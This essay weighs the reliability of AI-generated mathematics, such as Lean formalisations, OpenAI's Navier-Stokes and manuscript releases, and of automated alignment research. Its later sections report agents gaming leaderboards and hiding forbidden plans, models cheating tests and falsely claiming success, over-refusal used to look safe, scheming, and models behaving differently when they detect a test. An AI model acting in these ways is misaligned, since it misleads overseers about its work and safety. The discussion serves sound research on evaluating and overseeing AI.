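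AI systems can make such mistakes in large numbers. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a case involving Meta, which announced in the spring of 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the faithfulness of the translations mainly with other AI systems.

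Most of the remaining risk lies in the formal statement, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of a relevant kernel bug is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a problem with the axioms is the same, and the chance that the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one is 1 in 100. The chance that a verified theorem misleads its readers is then at most the sum of the three, or about 1 per cent.

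Lean's record also comes largely from people who were trying to prove what they said they were proving. A company that rewards a model for any proof the kernel accepts is using a different process. If the statement has a loophole or the kernel has a bug, thousands of automated attempts are more likely to find it than an author who isn't looking for one. Lean may therefore be somewhat less reliable with AI agents than it has been with human users. Checking the proof with an independent kernel and reading the statement carefully remove most of this worry.

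### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a singularity is possible.

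OpenAI had set groups of AI agents to work on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others trying to disprove it. After about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the company moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, replaced the model with a further trained version, and shared the best ideas among the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 7,500 hours to read them all.

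Nobody could give a success rate for this process because it had happened only once, with a model that changed partway through and people steering the agents towards whatever looked promising. That hardly matters to someone who believes the theorem because of the Lean proof. She relies on a different process, in which the kernel checks the proof and someone compares the formal statement with the prize problem.

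Comparing the Lean statement with the official Navier–Stokes problem is manageable. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean proof establishes two results for every positive viscosity. The first is that in unbounded space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar result for flows that are periodic in space. These correspond to alternatives C and D in the official problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution. His reaction is encouraging, though he did not say he had compared the Lean statement with his own.

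Reading the statement also keeps people from concluding more than was proved, as they might from a headline. The statement includes an external force, so neither it nor its verification in Lean shows that a fluid can develop a singularity without one.

### Where the formal proof differs from the written one

Bastounis and colleagues asked whether the Lean code also verifies the argument in OpenAI's paper. They illustrate the difficulty with the true claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean accepted the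 code might have concluded that her own proof was correct.

In the Navier–Stokes paper they found a similar but less serious mismatch. One lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function, N is a combination of derivatives, and φ is the unknown. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The written lemma and the closest Lean estimate then give, for each m and for constants Cₘ and Kₘ,

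- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k on a two-dimensional grid. Solving for φ means dividing each wave's coefficient by a number that can be nearly as small as 1/(1 + |k|), which can multiply the coefficient by almost 1 + |k|. If F has m + 4 controlled derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), up to a constant. Taking m derivatives of φ raises the exponent by m and the division raises it by 1, leaving (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite because the decay exponent, 3, is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a sum with decay exponent 4 instead, so it needs m + 5 derivatives.

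This is a real discrepancy, but it gives no reason to think the paper's estimate is false, since the sum with exponent 3 is also finite. It also does not undermine the main theorem, because the kernel has checked that the later Lean steps follow from the estimates they actually use, and F has derivatives of every order.

The other main example is a more substantial difference between the paper and the Lean proof. To show that two solutions of a constructed problem must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball in terms of the local size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies in space, and it is derived differently, without a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

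### Belief in the theorem and belief in the paper

Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other proof, because Lean has verified a different one. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, who led the critical study, thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem.

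The reply is plausible, but anyone who gives it concedes the critics' main point. If there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only the Lean one. A mathematician may be justified in believing the theorem because of the Lean proof, without being justified in believing every lemma in the paper. Her belief in the four-derivative estimate would have to come from reading the argument or from trusting the agents that wrote it. If she uses that estimate in her own research, she can't cite the Lean verification in support, even though the paper and the code appeared together.

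OpenAI says its repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. This is accurate if "the results" means the two main theorems, but a reader might easily take it to include the lemmas. A table linking each lemma to its exact Lean counterpart, and marking those without one, would show readers which parts of the paper Lean's kernel has checked and which still need a human referee.

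The difference also matters because mathematicians read proofs for their ideas. If the written argument contained an error that the Lean proof avoided, people who studied the written argument could, like the user with the cubic, learn a method that doesn't work while being right about the theorem.

### How far the undecidability argument reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. She sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

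The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no such n. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention when the set is empty. A translator who uses it gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the author did not define.

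The general argument runs as follows:

1. A faithful translator must translate the passage when n exists and refuse when it does not.
2. So it must be able to tell, for every polynomial on the list, whether n exists.
3. Polynomial equations can encode computer programs. With at least nine unknowns, one can write down, for any program, a polynomial for which n exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.
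4. No algorithm can always decide whether a program does that, even with the help of an oracle that says whether any program stops on a given input.
5. So no AI system can translate every such passage faithfully.

Bastounis and colleagues obtain questions at ever higher levels of difficulty by making the definition of n more complicated. They summarise this as showing that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, by which they mean any problem an algorithm could solve with a fixed number of successive limits.

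The third and fourth steps rest on well-established mathematics, but the first is doubtful. A person can translate "the king of France is bald" into German without finding out whether France has a king. Similarly, a translator can write in Lean that a smallest n exists and that r has the stated property, and leave the existence claim for someone to prove. If n does not exist, nobody will be able to complete the proof, which is the right outcome. The theorem rules out an algorithm that can always tell whether a definition succeeds, but not one that can express what the author wrote.

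The theorem also does not apply to a translator that may answer "unsure", though Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. Human translators have no known way around the limit either, so it is not a reason to trust their judgement over a machine's. Mathematicians already know that the basic notions in the Navier–Stokes statement are well defined. The mismatched lemmas and Meta's textbooks are therefore better reasons for caution than the theorem is, because they show what current systems do with ordinary texts.

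### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions, which included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function with a human-edited write-up, were among the most striking claims. A success rate for the fixed procedure would not automatically apply to them.

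About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 families with a formal proof and 216 without. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. This warning from the source is a defeater for belief in the unformalised results, and a reader would need further evidence to offset it.

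The first errors were found within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the revisions as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation, so not every revision corrected a mathematical error.

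The error rate depends on what one counts. The rows for work without a formal proof are based on the assumptions that the 42 per cent applies to manuscripts as well as to main results, and that all the faults were in work without such a proof.

| What one counts | Number | Withdrawn | Withdrawn or revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts | 722 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Manuscripts without a formal proof | about 419 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
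| All families | 372 | 0.3–0.8% | at most 4.6% |
| Families without a formal main result | about 216 | 0.5–1.4% | at most 7.9% |

The figures for families are ranges because the three withdrawn manuscripts could belong to one, two or three families. The second and fourth rows are the relevant ones for deciding whether to believe an unformalised result, because formally verified theorems improve the figures in the other two.

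### Why the known errors are a lower bound

Even the higher figures are weak evidence of how many manuscripts are wrong, since they count only the errors that someone had found within a day. Suppose people had carefully read a tenth of the 419 unformalised manuscripts and noticed half of the serious errors in those. They would have found about one serious error in 20, so three known faulty manuscripts would suggest about 60 in total, or 14 per cent. If they had read every manuscript and missed nothing, the total would be three. The record of corrections is compatible with both totals.

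News reports also disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters because a month without corrections is reassuring if OpenAI is systematically checking everything, but may only mean that few people have looked if corrections depend on volunteers.

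OpenAI promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so its repository is the best place to follow the count. Press reports are less reliable. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November, a number it took from an article published two days after the release. Infobae also cites an article in The Conversation, which says that some of the corrected manuscripts had faults that invalidated their conclusions, so the three withdrawals do not cover even all the serious errors found early on.

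Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean verification. His judgement is better evidence than the raw count of withdrawals because it draws on experience of how such proofs go wrong. But "most" could mean 60 per cent or 98 per cent, and only some rates in that range would justify belief.

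### Why success in Lean does not carry over

The same model produced both the formalised results and the others. Since 156 of its main results passed a strict test, a reader might think the remaining 216 are likely to be good as well.

The formalised results are not a random sample, because some proofs are much easier to formalise than others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because it used a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Results in subjects that the library covers well will therefore get formal proofs sooner. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, and reported that only one was formally verified. If he meant one of the 30, that is far below 42 per cent, which would be about 13.

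False results are also more likely to be left in the unformalised group, because nobody can complete a faithful formal proof of a false statement. Suppose that 10 per cent of the main results are false. All of these will be among the 58 per cent without a formal proof, so the error rate in that group will be 10/58, or about 17 per cent. Every successful formalisation makes the collection as a whole more trustworthy, but it can give readers less reason to believe the remaining results if attempts to formalise those have failed. Readers have less cause for concern if OpenAI hasn't tried to formalise them. A record of failed attempts would help readers tell which is the case.

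Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have separated two kinds of result that deserve different levels of trust. Fewer readers would have judged the other results by the reputation of the verified ones, though announcing them separately would not have made the other results any more likely to be true.

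### Selection is part of the process

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published those it judged significant enough. The published results therefore depend on both the model and OpenAI's selection, and the success rate of the two together can be very different from the model's own.

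Suppose a model offers a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 400 of the proofs (10 per cent) are correct. If the people or programs choosing results keep 90 per cent of the correct proofs and 1 per cent of the incorrect ones, they publish 360 correct and 36 incorrect results, so 91 per cent of the published results are correct. If they keep 10 per cent of the incorrect ones instead, they publish 360 of each, and only half of the published results are correct, although the model is equally good in both cases. Choosing results by significance can also lower the share that are correct, because a false proof of a famous conjecture looks more significant than a correct proof of something minor.

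Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well. These failures matter for an unformalised result, because a reader has to estimate how many wrong answers could have been selected by mistake. A list of unsolved problems would not be enough for this estimate, which also depends on how often the model reported failure and how often it produced a proof that someone rejected. The failures don't matter to someone who believes a theorem because Lean has checked it and a person has confirmed the statement, since Lean's check is equally good however often the model failed.

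According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland replied that such claims remain unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. His caution is justified, because the success rate of a single attempt can't be judged without knowing how many attempts were made. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, however.

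Google DeepMind's earlier test of its Aletheia system shows how many bad answers an automated filter can let through. The system attempted 700 questions that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open, and its own verifier kept 212 candidate answers. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5 per cent) technically correct, but only 13 of the 63, or 6.5 per cent of the graded answers, answered the question as Erdős had meant it.

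The other 50 correct answers resemble the faulty formal statements discussed earlier, because they relied on readings of the problems that were often trivial. Lean could have removed the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted those 50 if the formal statements had used the same readings. Even with perfect formal checking, only 13 of the 63 correct answers, or about 21 per cent, would have settled the question people cared about.

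These rates come from an older system working on one collection of problems, so they are not an estimate for OpenAI's model. But the method is worth copying. Google's graders examined the candidates that passed the filter, including the bad ones, and judged whether a proof was valid separately from whether it answered the right question. Specialists would learn far more about OpenAI's unformalised results by doing the same with a random sample of them than anyone can from the list of corrections.

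### Compounding and shared errors

Mathematicians build on one another's theorems, so small risks of error add up as they do in a long pipeline. If a new theorem relies on 20 earlier results, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A person who requires a 90 per cent success rate could then accept each of the 20 results but should not accept the proof that uses them all. Each result would need to be about 99.5 per cent likely to be true for the whole set to reach 90 per cent.

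Real results are seldom independent. If all 20 depend on one lemma and have no other source of error, they are either all true or all false, and the chance that they are all true is 98 per cent. If no two of them can be false together, the 20 chances of error add up to 40 per cent, and the chance that they are all true is 60 per cent. Without any information about dependence, she can conclude only that the probability is between 60 and 98 per cent.

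Shared errors have a different effect on someone who uses a whole collection of papers. Suppose there are 100 papers, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right. On average two will be wrong, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one paper is wrong, but it is extremely unlikely that more than ten are. If the only possible error is in a lemma that all 100 depend on, there is a 98 per cent chance that none is wrong and a 2 per cent chance that all are. A laboratory that has built a research programme on the papers may fear the shared lemma more than independent errors.

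The sign error was a small example of this. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, but there was only one original mistake. It would be misleading to count this as three failures of the model, or to treat three papers that share a lemma as three independent pieces of support for the method behind them. Townsend said he was not surprised that an error had spread through several manuscripts.

Readers can allow for such connections only if they know about them. OpenAI's revisions made some of the dependencies clearer. A map of which results use which would let specialists check the most widely used lemmas first. Formalising an argument that 30 papers rely on, for example, would protect all 30 from an error in it.

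In Lean, an error in a proof cannot spread this way because the kernel checks every result that a later proof uses, but a mistranslated definition still can. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one false translation in Lean's main library could invalidate everything built on it. This is slightly too strong, since the later theorems would still be true as written in Lean. But readers would misunderstand them, and anyone who applied them using the usual meanings of their terms could draw false conclusions.

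### Yang–Mills and a proof that nobody outside can read

On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. It released the model's output for experts to study. OpenAI also said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI gave control of the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

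Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the result as a proof of interacting quantum field theories with gauge fields and fermions in four dimensions. The Yang–Mills problem on the Clay Institute's list also requires proving a mass gap, which roughly means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Even a reader who trusts OpenAI completely therefore has no good reason to believe, from the announcement alone, that the model has solved the prize problem.

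She has little evidence for the existence claim except the company's word. The main claim of the Navier–Stokes announcement is true, as far as anyone knows, but that announcement came with a Lean proof. The October manuscripts provide a larger track record for the model, but most of them took about three hours of computing each, and the proportion of errors among the unformalised ones is unknown. Neither record includes proofs of more than a thousand pages.

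Length matters because even a low error rate adds up. If each page independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being free of serious errors, a 1,147-page proof would have only about a 32 per cent chance of containing none. For a 90 per cent chance, the model could make no more than about one serious error in 11,000 pages. These figures are too pessimistic if authors can repair most errors, or if the agents have already found and removed many of them. But a record of short proofs that are right 98 per cent of the time would not be enough to justify trusting a proof this long.

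If the committee approves the proof, outsiders will have a better source in the specialists who examined it. But five people can miss a gap in 1,147 pages. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the one in Kempe's far shorter proof. With a Lean version, the physicists would mainly have to confirm that the formal statement describes the theory they have in mind.

In the meantime, the lack of a release is weak evidence against the proof. Suppose a reader starts with 80 per cent confidence in the proof, and thinks the chance of a release within a year is 50 per cent if the proof is correct and 5 per cent if it is incorrect. After a year without a release, her confidence should fall to about 68 per cent. If she thinks the committee would need several years even for a correct proof, her confidence should hardly fall.

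## Automated alignment research, where errors may go unnoticed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It includes experiments, such as training a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, and judgements, such as whether a set of experiments gives enough reason to release a new model. No program can check such a judgement the way Lean checks a proof. For many known faults, however, researchers have benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's answers. AI agents have already done well at improving those scores, but it is much less clear whether that is a reason to trust their judgement.

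### Ten failures with a benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models. Kirchner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.8. The faults were caving in to a user's false belief, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, deceiving, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, revealing private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

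For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method in a short paper, written before it saw any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules. For example, the agents could not use benchmark data or train the small model to imitate a stronger one. Training took about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Each agent then started its next proposal.

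Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. If 1 is a perfect score, the share of the gap that a method closes on a benchmark is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 43 per cent, although the ordinary average is 63 per cent. If the score on even one benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

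The best method against deception closed 82 per cent of the gap. The small model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when the user offered a tip for the answer he wanted. The method trained the model to give the answer it gave when asked plainly in both situations. It also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting every statement.

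### Results on tests the agents had not seen

The agents knew that each fault had a further benchmark, but the operating system prevented them from reading it. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard did better on this hidden benchmark than the untrained model. If each method had been as likely to do harm as good, this would have happened about once in 1,000 tries.

For each fault, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best hidden score and tested it in two more ways. The first test used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios, talks to the model under test, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods lowered this rating for almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The second test applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

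The improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits, the winning method for hidden instructions lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, so the trained model still behaved badly in many conversations. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well, so the later benchmark gains did not visibly improve the audit results.

The safeguards also missed a decline in instruction following. The experiment rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the samples were so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance.

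The agents also competed with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, whereas the people could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The score falls to zero when one benchmark fails to improve, which puts ideas that can't be revised at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues sensibly decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

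### Which process passed the tests

The experiment supports trust in a fairly specific kind of belief, namely that a method found in this way will reduce a known fault, as measured by further tests for that fault. A person could be justified in believing this about the next such method without reading its code. Ten successes out of ten are not conclusive, since a process that succeeds 74 per cent of the time would succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20. Success here also means only doing better than the untrained model.

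The process also includes much human work. People chose the faults and inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. They also required several benchmarks per fault, and a further experiment shows how important this was. When agents had only one benchmark to work with for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 per cent). Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams working on disguised harmful requests. Every team improved the score on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods changed almost nothing on the benchmarks that the teams had not used.

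People also had to foresee shortcuts. In a week-long run, twelve agents trained a model with 32 billion parameters to avoid ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring model, at 48.0, refused too many harmless requests, so an automatic check rejected it. The best accepted model scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected models, 69 failed this check. Researchers had installed it in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. If the same agents worked on a fault whose shortcuts nobody had foreseen, the process would be different, and this study's success rate would not apply to it.

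Some agents cheated, and Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. The hidden benchmark defends well against lucky scores, since luck on one test doesn't carry over to another. The 2.4 per cent figure is less certain. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on every flagged attempt, so the count could omit a kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise, much as in Roxanne's bootstrapping.

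One part of the study comes closer to what AI companies might do. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the agent had spent 60 hours improving its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, so the result is weaker evidence than the scores on hidden benchmarks.

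### Errors that reviewers share

A benchmark can show that a model deceives less often in certain tests. Someone still has to decide what this implies about how the model will behave with more power and less supervision. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could get such judgements wrong without anyone noticing. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they examine a plan in which each generation of agents does the research on whether the next one is safe. The plan's final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

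1. Nobody can safely find out whether a very capable system would cause a disaster by giving it the opportunity. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.
2. Such judgements are fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to assess, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Here, though, human judgement is systematically flawed.
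3. Agents that learn these tasks from human approval learn to produce what people find convincing, and this includes convincing mistakes.
4. Reviewers with the same flaws in their judgement will miss those mistakes, and so will agents trained on the reviewers' verdicts.
5. Most sciences correct their errors through later experiments and practical failures. In this case, the practical failure could be the release of a dangerous system.
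6. So a safety assessment could survive extensive checking and still be badly wrong, although no agent intended to mislead anyone.

The third and fourth steps can raise the measured success rate while making the accepted papers less reliable. Suppose that 20 of every 100 papers by an agent contain an obvious error, another five contain a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, they reject 18.5 papers and miss 6.5 faulty ones. The developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts. Obvious errors fall to two in 100, but subtle ones rise to ten because the training rewards arguments that merely look sound. Reviewers then reject only 2.8 papers and miss 9.2 faulty ones. The apparent success rate has risen from 81.5 to 97.2 per cent, but the share of accepted papers that contain an error has also risen, from about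 8 to about 9.5 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and training might reduce both kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that agents' mistakes will be harder to spot than people's. The mistakes may be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers may also rush because agents produce so much, and some arguments about very advanced systems may be too difficult for any person to follow.

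All this is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often it happens. Somebody caught the errors they cite from current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. They accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with an agent's help. This would give a detection rate for planted errors, though the rate for accidental errors might differ.

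Their third step is also weaker when agents learn from something other than approval. For example, an agent that predicts the result of an experiment can learn from the result itself, regardless of what its reviewers would have predicted. The argument is strongest for conclusions that no available experiment can settle, which may include the conclusion that a powerful new system is safe to release.

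### Sound papers and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can also fail when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the ten factors of two multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent.

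But all ten papers may rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the assessor thinks this theory is 90 per cent likely to be correct, and that if it is wrong, the results would have looked equally reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it, but one experiment that didn't depend on the theory could reduce it much more.

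Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse with automated research than with human research, because copies of an agent share their training and assumptions. An assessor could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers so that there are fewer connections to trace, but she would depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks of probabilities that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This works better, but it covers only the connections somebody has thought of.

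### The case for trusting agents beyond measured tasks

The best case for trusting agents on tasks that nobody can score starts from a distinction in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People can evaluate an output itself, for example by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, for example by considering the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more when the output is hard to judge. This view fits well with process reliabilism.

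Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by whether a number went up, as the agents' work was in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In what he calls normal science, people interpret experiments and test those interpretations with new experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue. Much alignment research resembles normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, and he considers a safety assessment at least partly conceptual.

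He argues that people can extend trust to the harder work by studying how agents generalise. Suppose researchers can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. Agents that are good at experiments could run a huge number of such studies. Even in conceptual work, researchers can ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended, or plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a new review method helps people find them.

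The claim relies on a second track record, of how often success on checkable tasks has predicted success on harder ones. This makes it stronger than the claim that an agent which is good at coding is probably good at judgement. If that pattern had held across many kinds of research, including judgements that later events confirmed or refuted, a person would have some inductive support for trusting an agent's next judgement before anyone could check it. People trust human experts in much the same way.

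Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure how well an agent generalises to a task if nobody can assess its performance on that task. Suppose an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent's skill won't help it design one that does. This is a serious objection to the final step of Carlsmith's ladder, but not to the steps below it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest testing agents on research projects completed after the models' training cutoff, where the correct judgement is already known.

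The evidence so far gives little support for taking the steps without testing them. Methods optimised on a single benchmark failed to carry over even to other benchmarks for the same fault. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did nearly all the engineering for two research papers but drew poor conclusions from small tests. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction did about as well as 30 that started from human ideas. This seems to point the other way, but those agents had a score that exposed a bad choice after about half an hour of training, and nobody has such a score for choosing between two theories of scheming.

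Success on measured tasks can therefore support trust in a similar unmeasured task, to the extent that someone has tested whether success carries over between comparable pairs of tasks. This support could be substantial in experimental alignment research, where most questions eventually get an answer. It is much weaker for a verdict on a system more capable than any before it, because no earlier case at that level has a known answer. The agents' reliability on less capable systems is local, like an image recogniser's reliability on upright buses. Carlsmith adds that the method fails if an AI system deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it generalises. In that case, the process that researchers tested would not be the one they later used.

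### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in tests even if no one designed it to, because it may be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how it can distort a measurement in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

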